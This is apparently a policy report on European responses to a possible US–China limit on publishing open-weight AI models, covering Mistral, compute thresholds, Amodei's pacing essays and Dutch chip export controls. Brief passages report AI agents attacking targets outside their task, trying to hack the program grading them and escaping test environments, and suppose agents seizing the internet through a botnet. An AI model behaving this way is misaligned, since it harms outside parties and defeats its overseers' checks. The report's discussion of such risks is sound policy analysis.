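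The date when European models would reach the limit depends on how fast they improve. At 10 points a year, they would reach it 19 months after October 2026, and at 20 points a year, in less than 10 months. The date depends even more on where the limit is set.

| Line frozen at the level of | ECI | First European model above it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 152 | Large 4, already published |
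| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 157 | January 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed, June 2026) | 162 | June 2027 |
| Best closed model on January 1, 2027 | 170 | December 2027 |

Companies improve unevenly. Mistral published Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 almost 11 months later. If it kept to that schedule and to the average pace of improvement, Large 5 would arrive in September 2027 at about 167. A limit of 170 would allow that release and first block one in the summer of 2028, while a limit of 157 would block Large 5.

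A limit could also move with the frontier. If it covered only models less than six months behind the best closed model, it would never restrict a developer that stayed 11 months behind, so European governments could accept it without giving anything up. It would restrict China's developers, who are about four months behind.

### Limits A, B and C applied to three models

Hypothetical limits on capability, compute and timing would affect Large 4, Apertus 1.5 and FLUX 3 Image Klein very differently. All three models are already public, so the table shows what would have happened if each limit had been in force in Europe when their developers finished them.

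| Limit | Large 4 | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | FLUX 3 Image Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the hacking skill of the best Chinese open models | Very close to the line | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, at 10^25 operations | Probably blocked | Allowed, 25 percent below the line | Allowed |
| B, at 10^26 operations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| C, six months' delay for frontier models | Depends on the definition of "frontier" | Allowed | Allowed |

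A model that is 11 months behind can still get this result for limit A because hacking skill is different from general ability, and Mistral trained Large 4 with security work in mind. On CyberGym-E2E, the test of finding and fixing software flaws, Large 4 matched MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 79 percent and beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Stanciuc puts at 76, though both models are ahead of it on the general index. A limit on hacking skill could therefore stop Mistral's next model even if a limit on general ability would not.

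A capability limit based on the same test could restrict the wrong models. Suppose the two governments had banned the publication of any model that scored above 75 percent. Going by the published results, the ban would have covered Large 4 but not Claude Opus 5.5, which scored near zero because it refused the work. It also would not have covered GLM-5.3, which scored 29 percent, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page ranks it as the best open model for hacking. Unless testers first remove each model's refusals, the limit restricts the models that refuse least.

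Limit A would be unlikely to restrict Apertus. Hacking a network takes many steps in a row, and the head of deep learning at Artificialy, the Ticino company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.5 is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The limit would not restrict image generators either, because they can't hack networks.

Whether limit C covered Large 4 would depend on how it defined a frontier model. Large 4 would be exempt if the term meant only models near the top in general ability. If it also included models near the top in hacking, Mistral could not have published the weights before April 6, 2027, six months after the preview began. By then the closed frontier would probably have gained another 7 points, and Large 4 would have been about 16 months behind it at release. The wait would hurt Mistral less if Moonshot and DeepSeek had to wait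 too.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing, for example by cleaning their data better or improving the design of the network. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the ECI trend with records of training compute and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a model takes C₀ operations today, then after t years an equally capable one takes

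C = C₀ / 6^t.

At a sixfold yearly fall, what needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). After two years it will need 2.8 × 10^24, less than half of what the larger Apertus 1.5 took. The yearly rate is hard to measure, but the conclusion holds even if the fall is only threefold a year, since the tenfold drop would then take 25 months.

This matters to Mistral because its cluster is small. At the efficiency the Apertus team achieved, 3,800 chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^26 operations, so Mistral is far from reaching a limit at that level. But if it kept up with the best methods, then 13 months after training Large 4 it could use the same amount of computation to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations now, and stay under the limit. It might not keep up, since the leading laboratories don't publish all their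 methods.

Developers can already build capable small models with little compute. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 26 for Large 4, which has about 40 times as many parameters. Even if Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 27B on 36 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below 10^25.

Negotiators could lower the threshold as training methods improve, but they would have to divide it by six every year to hold the permitted capability constant. A limit that began at 10^26 FLOP would fall below the compute used to train Apertus 1.5 within two years. It would then forbid a university to repeat a training run that had produced a weak and harmless model with older methods. A falling threshold would restrict inefficient developers first, and they are rarely the dangerous ones.

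### Would a European release add risk?

The risk that a release adds depends on what people can already download. Large 4 probably added little, because Chinese models were already useful to attackers in October. On the day Mistral published its weights, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from the code of security fixes, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes before the updates reach users. An attacker may not even have to remove a model's refusals first. CAISI found that the safeguards of the older GLM-5.2 did not stop it from helping agents develop exploits.

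There are good objections to this reasoning. If every developer points to somebody else's model, the capability available to attackers keeps rising even though no single release seems to matter. Models also miss different flaws, so an attacker with two models may find more than an attacker with only the better one. If American sanctions made cloud companies drop Chinese models, a European one might become the easiest strong model to rent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

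For now, the availability of Chinese alternatives is the stronger consideration, at least for a model ranked as low as Large 4. It would carry less weight once a US–China limit stopped Chinese developers from publishing better models. If the frontier were then at 170 and the best open models trailed it by their usual 8 points, they would stay at about 162 until Europe passed that level around June 2027. After that, each stronger European release would improve on the best model anyone could download.

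In hacking, that could happen with Mistral's next model. The best open models are fairly close to the closed ones at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open models, and in October Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind. Large 4 is near the top of the open models, so Mistral would not need a year to catch up before it published the strongest hacking model anyone could download. Defenders would also want such a model more than they do today, because a hospital that had to run one on its own servers would have no newer Chinese model to choose.

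## What have Europeans said about slowing frontier AI?

No US–China release limit exists, so European governments and developers have not said how they would respond to one. The closest evidence is their reaction in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down. The president of the European Commission supported him. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and the French finance minister accused American companies of protecting their lead.

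### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. First, AI had started to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement. He feared this could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their models. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

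Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers would keep training models but take longer to test and correct each one, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

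His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
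3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Constantin describes evaluators with desks, badges and company laptops who are free to publish what they find. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed that developers needed to pace themselves. Puel (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel also found Anthropic's commitments modest.

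The essay linked pacing to export controls. Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). American developers can slow down more safely if their Chinese rivals cannot catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

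China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Europe also has a stake in the export controls through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety without loosening export controls. He also outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. None of these would ban publishing weights, although a government that required tests before release would soon have to decide what to do with an open model that failed them.

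### Von der Leyen's speech

Four days after the first essay, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She adopted Amodei's phrase, "pace the frontier". She said the heads of the most advanced companies were saying that it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that if they were clear about it, the EU should be too. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also warned about hacking and about AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

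Von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts. She named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners for work on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. She also referred to "others", but did not name the United States or China.

She also said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" and could still get the most value from it, for example in factories, hospitals and farming. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from her 2025 address, which treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

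This remark makes a release limit easier to accept, because if Europe gains mostly from using AI, it loses little by giving up the right to publish a frontier model. But a hospital that wants to use AI without depending on a foreign supplier needs a good model it can run itself. Under a strict limit, that model would keep falling further behind the hosted services.

Other parts of the address suggest resistance to rules written elsewhere. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) insisted that the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans. She also promised to use every available tool to rebalance trade with China, with which the EU runs a deficit of €1 billion a day. Given these positions, she would find it much easier to adopt a limit that Europeans had helped to write than an identical one written without them.

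The speech committed the Commission to very little. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its own list of initiatives from the address, has three entries on AI: the meeting with laboratories, continued work with partners, and a set of industrial AI projects in health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space, which the Commission planned to present in November. The list contains no new rule on training or publishing models.

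Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, thought von der Leyen had been unusually direct about the dangers. But he told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for what to do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had joined the industry in loosening digital rules. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

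Constantin instead complains that Amodei never mentions Europe, although EU law already requires much of what he asks for. The AI Act does require adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident reports, but it does not require developers to house outside evaluators, and it does not limit how fast a model may improve. Von der Leyen therefore had no power under existing law to enforce the pacing she endorsed.

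It is unclear whether the meeting with the laboratories has taken place. National leaders did take up the subject in Dublin in November, when they discussed how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling the risks (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). These two aims conflict when the industry's best product is an open model that is good at hacking.

### Objections to slowing down

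Some Europeans rejected a slowdown regardless of who proposed it. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that it was time "to accelerate". Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) also quotes Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, who called the debate irrelevant for European firms because they first had to catch up.

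The German ministry was responding to a stronger proposal than Amodei's. He had ruled out stopping, and in November he again called it infeasible and undesirable. The ministry might therefore tolerate a mild limit. Its concern about sovereignty is harder to address, because it would apply to even a mild request from other countries for Europe to hold back.

Abbou's point can support the opposite conclusion. A developer that is behind should welcome a slowdown among the leaders, as long as it doesn't have to slow down too. The time it needs to catch up is

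months = 12 × gap / (its gain per year − the frontier's gain per year).

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Large 4 was roughly 14 points behind the frontier's trend line when Mistral published it, and the frontier gains about 14 points a year. If Mistral also gains 14 points a year, it never catches up. If the leading laboratories halved their pace and Mistral kept to 14, it would catch up in about two years. (This is optimistic, since developers that are behind learn from the leaders' methods and would probably slow down somewhat as well.)

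European firms had a commercial reason to welcome Amodei's plan, but most of those who spoke criticized it, probably because they did not expect the slowdown to stay voluntary or to apply only to the leaders. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, described the plan to Reuters as "Making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". That is not quite what Amodei proposed, since his first step applies to frontier developers. But he did promise that pacing would preserve the American lead, which is unlikely to reassure a French minister.

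### Objections to thresholds

Ben Brooks, the head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, made the narrower objection that using "arbitrary thresholds" to enforce a gap between the big laboratories and newcomers would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier.

Brooks's warning about an enforced gap fits a release limit better than it fits Amodei's essay. A limit on models less than six months behind the frontier would not affect Europe for now, but it would guarantee that open models never caught up. This limit therefore looks like the easiest one for European governments to support, but it would be among the hardest for open developers to accept.

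European firms are already subject to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs have signed the Code of Practice. A developer that crosses that threshold can still publish its model, whereas a release limit would prohibit publication above a similar threshold. The firms' acceptance of the EU's threshold is therefore only weak evidence that they would accept a US–China one.

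Such a limit poses little threat to Black Forest Labs for now. The company seems to object partly on principle and partly because it worries about how the rules might change next.

### Objections to who writes the rules

Mistral's statement said the risks of AI had been clear for months and accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to strengthen their market position through regulation that favoured them. Raphael Auphan, the chief operating officer of Proton, the Swiss company that works with the Apertus team, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, argued that if a few large companies define what is dangerous, choose the inspectors and get an exemption from competition law, they are no longer being regulated in any real sense.

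In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised a similar suspicion, pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic also competes with Mistral's models.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the proposal may still be good, since a company can gain from a rule that is also right. Mistral, meanwhile, would gain from having no such rule. Some evidence suggests the concern is sincere. Constantin notes that more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a pacing mechanism in July, before Amodei wrote his essay, and Anthropic accepted outside evaluators while its rivals were still free to refuse them. Kersting's objection to the second step is still strong, because an agreement among competitors about how fast to improve their products needs a public authority to police it.

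Delangue opposed slowing down but endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. A European developer could likewise open its laboratory to evaluators while keeping the right to publish its models. But Delangue's support for evaluation does not settle what should happen if evaluators find a serious danger in an open-weight model the week before its release, whereas a release limit would.

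A treaty between the US and Chinese governments would remove part of this objection, because public authorities would write the rules, but it would strengthen another part. Europeans who resent rules shaped by American companies are unlikely to feel better about rules shaped by two foreign governments, at least one of which listens closely to those companies.

The three hypothetical limits would provoke these objections to different degrees:

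| Objection | Limit A (capability) | Limit B (compute) | Limit C (six-month delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe should be speeding up | Strong once a European model nears the line | Strong at 10^25, weak for now at 10^26 | Moderate, since training can continue |
| The threshold is arbitrary | Weaker if tests measure real danger | Strong, since compute is a rough guide | Depends on who counts as "frontier" |
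| Others wrote the rules | Strong, unless Europeans help design the tests | Strong | Strong, but Mistral already releases in stages |

The most useful concession to Europe would be a role in designing the tests for limit A. This would address two of the objections, and it matches what von der Leyen offered to work on.

### Rules without a seat

The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that Europe has rules for AI but no seat in negotiations over it. A country's bargaining power over frontier AI depends on what it can build or withhold, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The two countries' presidents met repeatedly in 2026 with no European present. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that von der Leyen's speech drew a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, and that sceptics also pointed out that most leading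 developers are based outside Europe. The EU can regulate what those companies sell in Europe, but not what they train in California or Hangzhou.

One reply is that the EU has influence because American and Chinese developers want European customers. If the EU required a safety test before sale, a large developer might run the test on every model to avoid maintaining a separate version for Europe.

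This influence is greatest over companies with European revenue to lose, and weaker over a Chinese developer that gives its weights away, earns little in Europe and could bar European users in its licence. It also depends on the Commission's willingness to use the law, and the Commission has yet to fine anyone. The EU's market therefore gives it some say over how American companies behave, but doesn't oblige the US and Chinese presidents to consult it.

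Another reply is that Europe could help test models. A US–China limit would need tests that both governments trust, and neither is likely to trust the other's laboratories. Von der Leyen's offer to cooperate on evaluation and verification suggests that the Commission sees an opportunity. Britain has the strongest claim to this role because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. The day after von der Leyen's speech, King Charles also hosted technology leaders in Scotland to discuss AI's risks, which shows British interest but not what the British government would do about a release limit.

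Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, pointed to a weakness in this reply. She saw the invitation to the labs as a sign that Europe was positioning itself to govern frontier risks. But she warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate models, builds on itself. People who have never trained a frontier model may not know where to look for its faults. If she is right, von der Leyen's two messages are in tension, because if Europe stops building at the frontier, it will gradually get worse at judging what others build there. Lemke concluded that Europe needed enough technical depth in models and hardware, but not that it had to win the race.

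The US and China may also listen to Europe because it could undermine their agreement. Once Mistral comes close to building a model above the agreed limit, the two governments have a practical reason to consult France. The Commission could not easily threaten to undermine the agreement after endorsing pacing, but it would not need to, because Mistral's release schedule would be enough to give Europe influence.

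### From voluntary slowing to a release limit

These statements are an imperfect guide to how Europeans would respond to a release limit, because they are about how fast companies should improve their models, not whether companies may give them away. A ban on publishing weights would affect Anthropic little, but it would take away much of what distinguishes Mistral from Anthropic. Mistral is therefore likely to oppose a release limit more strongly than it opposed the essay.

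Mistral's conduct supports the same conclusion. On September 18 Reuters reported that the company had rejected Amodei's appeal. Less than six weeks later Mistral published Large 4, the strongest hacking model any European developer had released. It had already planned the release, so this was not a reply to Amodei, but the debate evidently did not persuade it to wait. The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that European firms would not voluntarily follow a US–China limit.

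The evidence about governments is weaker. Lescure is a finance minister and was talking about the motives of American companies. A French interior or defence minister who saw a test in which an open model broke into a hospital network might weigh the matter differently. Germany's digital ministry is one ministry in a coalition government. Neither was responding to a proposal that China had accepted, and China's agreement would weaken the charge that such a proposal serves American companies.

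Von der Leyen's support is stronger evidence that she sympathizes with slowing frontier AI than that the EU would act. She argued that Europe should listen when the people who build the technology ask for restraint, and she would find it hard to abandon that position if the American and Chinese governments asked for it too. But a general ban on publishing weights would need a new EU law, which the member states would have to vote for. Eight member states have backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Even if all eight voted for a binding EU limit, it would need the support of at least seven more.

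## How has Europe handled US chip controls on China?

European governments have already had to decide whether to restrict their own technology because of US–China rivalry. The Dutch government has tightened its rules on chipmaking machines four times since 2018, largely under American pressure. Each change usually took most of a year, and the government still has not adopted all the restrictions US officials want. In early December 2026, the US Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that would give it 150 days to adopt the remaining ones.

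### Why the Netherlands matters

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. ASML, the Dutch company that owns part of Mistral, makes most of the world's advanced lithography machines. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines.

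A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, though this is slow and ruins more chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a main chip that the Chinese company SMIC had made on DUV machines. Other chipmakers had reached the same level of detail about five years earlier. The repeated patterns have to line up almost perfectly, so export rules classify immersion machines by overlay, the alignment error in nanometres when a machine prints one pattern on top of another.

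American companies make many other chipmaking tools but no comparable lithography machines. The US government therefore needed cooperation from the Netherlands and, to a lesser extent, Japan, where Nikon makes immersion lithography machines.

### Four Dutch decisions

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. US officials objected, and Reuters later reported that they had raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte and shown his government intelligence on how China might use the technology. The licence expired in June 2019 before ASML shipped the machine. The government did not renew it and has not allowed any EUV machines to be shipped to China since. The government did not need a new law to do this because EUV machines were already on the EU's export control list.

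The request to restrict DUV machines was harder to grant because ASML was already selling many of them to China. In mid-2022, US officials pressed for a ban that would have included older models. That October, the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking tools, and in January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. None of the three governments published the terms.

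The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the resulting export controls in a letter to parliament in March 2023. She gave national security as the reason and named neither China nor ASML. The government published the rule in June, and from September 1 it required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less to any country outside the EU. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models, but not the older ones whose export the Americans had also wanted to stop.

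In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two of those older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to a Chinese factory for making advanced chips. The Dutch government began requiring a licence to export both models in September 2024. It extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, four months after the United States expanded its controls again.

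| What US officials wanted | What the Dutch government did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| No EUV machines for China (2018) | Let ASML's licence lapse in June 2019 | About a year |
| No immersion DUV machines, old or new (2022) | Required a licence for the most precise ones from September 2023 | 11 months from the US rules |
| Control of two older immersion models (October 2023) | Required a licence for them from September 2024 | 11 months |
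| Controls on a wider range of tools (December 2024) | Required a licence for some measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025 | 4 months |

A licence requirement still lets the government approve some sales, such as one to a factory that makes simple chips for washing machines. ASML also still services machines in China, although US officials asked in 2024 for this servicing to stop.

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the 2023 rule. According to its annual reports, they were €2.9 billion in 2022 (14 percent of its total), €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024 (36 percent). ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders that it had only then been able to fill. Chinese customers also had good reason to buy what they could before the next restriction. A widely expected partial control can therefore temporarily increase sales of what remains legal.

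The share has since fallen. ASML expects China to provide around 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). That is still a lot of money because ASML has grown so much. It sold €11.7 billion worth of goods and services in the third quarter, and a fifth of sales at that pace would be about €9.4 billion a year.

### How American law reaches Dutch machines

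The Dutch government had its own security reasons. In 2023, its intelligence service described China as the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and ASML reported that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. But the timing of the government's decisions follows the American rules too closely for those concerns to fully explain them.

The US government can claim authority over a machine built in the Netherlands in two ways, one of which depends on the machine's American parts. Normally, US export rules apply to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. If a €60 million machine contains €6 million of such parts, the share is 10 percent and ASML does not need an American licence. For the two older immersion models, the October 2023 rule cut the threshold to zero, so a single controlled American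 part was enough. ASML could hardly avoid using one, because its San Diego factory makes the light sources.

The other way is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which can apply to a foreign product with no American parts if it was made with American software, technology or equipment.

The zero threshold did not apply to machines covered by the exporting country's own controls. When the Dutch government added the two models to its list in September 2024, ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington, so the Netherlands regained the licensing decision by adopting the American rule. Similarly, when the United States expanded the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls.

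### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to use the same method on a much larger scale. Their bill is U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. As introduced in April, it would work like this:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet make well in large quantities, and the Chinese factories that matter most. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay.
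2. American diplomats ask allies to stop exporting that equipment to China, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify that every ally has complied or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies that are visibly making progress.
4. For any country named, the United States applies the controls itself. It can claim authority over the machines, or restrict how foreign companies use essential American components in them.

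The United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would mostly be exempt. The law would expire after five years.

The bill defines foreign products broadly, covering machines with any controlled American content and machines containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every chip fits that description, so a Dutch company could not avoid coverage by replacing its American suppliers.

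The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters have since arranged to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal also reports that, as a concession, ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. The original text would have forbidden such servicing.

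Congress will probably vote in mid-December. If the president signed the bill in the last week of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027. The Dutch government took about 11 months to make each of its two rules on immersion lithography machines. To meet the deadline, it would have to work twice as fast on rules that go much further.

### The Dutch and Chinese replies

Dutch ministers were in Washington in June to argue against the bill, their second such visit in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that ASML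 might be unable to do any business in China under the bill. He said the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed.

The campaign grew more urgent in December. In Paris with President Emmanuel Macron, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill exceptionally unwise and said existing agreements were enough. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage the United States wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On December 4, Jetten announced he would appeal to Congress directly.

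The members of parliament have a point, because ASML pays for research partly out of its Chinese sales, and a Chinese factory that can't buy Dutch machines has a strong incentive to help a Chinese company build alternatives. The US responds that China is trying to replace ASML anyway, and that each machine it receives in the meantime lets it make more chips. This argument has become stronger as demand from AI companies elsewhere has grown. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, but ASML's quarterly profit more than doubled in a year, to €5 billion, so it could better afford the loss now than in 2023.

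The Dutch government will probably complain but eventually comply. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, says the bill has almost no chance of failing while it is attached to the defence budget. ASML could not easily defy American law, since it needs its San Diego factory and sells to American chipmakers.

China has so far answered chip controls mostly by restricting exports that other countries need. Three days after the Netherlands published its 2023 rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment, would need licences. It did not call this retaliation, but the timing suggests that it was.

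### Who speaks for the EU

National governments decide on export licences under the EU's dual-use regulation. In 2023 the Netherlands negotiated with the United States and Japan without other EU members, even though the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML contain German mirrors and lasers.

The European Commission wants member states to coordinate their export controls more closely. In a January 2024 white paper, it warned that separate national control lists would leave gaps in the EU's single market and let outsiders put pressure on one member at a time. It proposed a forum where governments could discuss controls at a political level, and consultation before any government adopted a new list. Several governments were wary because export licences involve national security, and they did not want the Commission to gain a say in it.

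Pressure from Congress has brought EU countries closer together. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, heard some of their objections by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

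Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that nothing leaks. This may be true of illegal exports, but the sponsors of the MATCH Act are mainly worried about legal ones, such as the older immersion machines ASML has sold to China under licence. The five supporting governments make up less than a fifth of the EU's members, and their support has not given the Netherlands a way to stop Congress.

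### What the Nexperia dispute cost

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and on September 29, 2025 it extended the blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used an emergency supply law from 1952 to give himself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive within days. Court papers later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempted from the blacklist. Karremans denied acting on American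 instructions.

On October 4 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Nexperia makes most of its silicon in Europe but sends about 70 percent of it to China to be cut up and packaged. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) in profit.

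The solution came from a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea on October 30. The White House then announced that China would allow exports of the chips again, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, but the court's measures remained in place.

European ministers learned from the dispute that China can hurt their industries quickly by withholding very cheap goods. They also learned that the United States may settle with China while a European government is still dealing with the consequences of a step the Americans had encouraged. China's reaction to the MATCH Act could be milder, because requiring an export licence is less hostile than taking control of a company, but Sjoerdsma and his colleagues still have to allow for the possibility that it won't be.

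### Pax Silica

The State Department has also invited allies to work together. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies that AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition to compete with China and counts eleven signatory countries. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* consists of general commitments to economic security and reliable supply chains.

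The Pax Silica alliance grew quickly because joining required little of members. Ten more countries signed in June 2026, bringing the group to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The Netherlands joined that month, while its trade minister was lobbying against the MATCH Act. Bean notes that critics call the alliance unfocused and object that nothing in it is binding.

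In a second text from the June summit, nearly three dozen countries committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This text was more awkward for Europeans, because an EU member that signed it would still have to apply the AI Act.

In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries thought the definitions were vague, disagreed with the wording on superintelligence, and saw a risk to their freedom to make their own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

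The argument over the word "superintelligence" was probably about what governments would be committing to, as well as style. Trump uses the term for all AI, but researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. The AI Act has its own definitions, and a government that signed a text with different ones could later face a dispute over which technologies it had promised to protect. Vague terms carry the same risk. A promise to prevent "unauthorised technology transfers" could mean guarding a factory's blueprints or, one day, keeping model weights off the internet.

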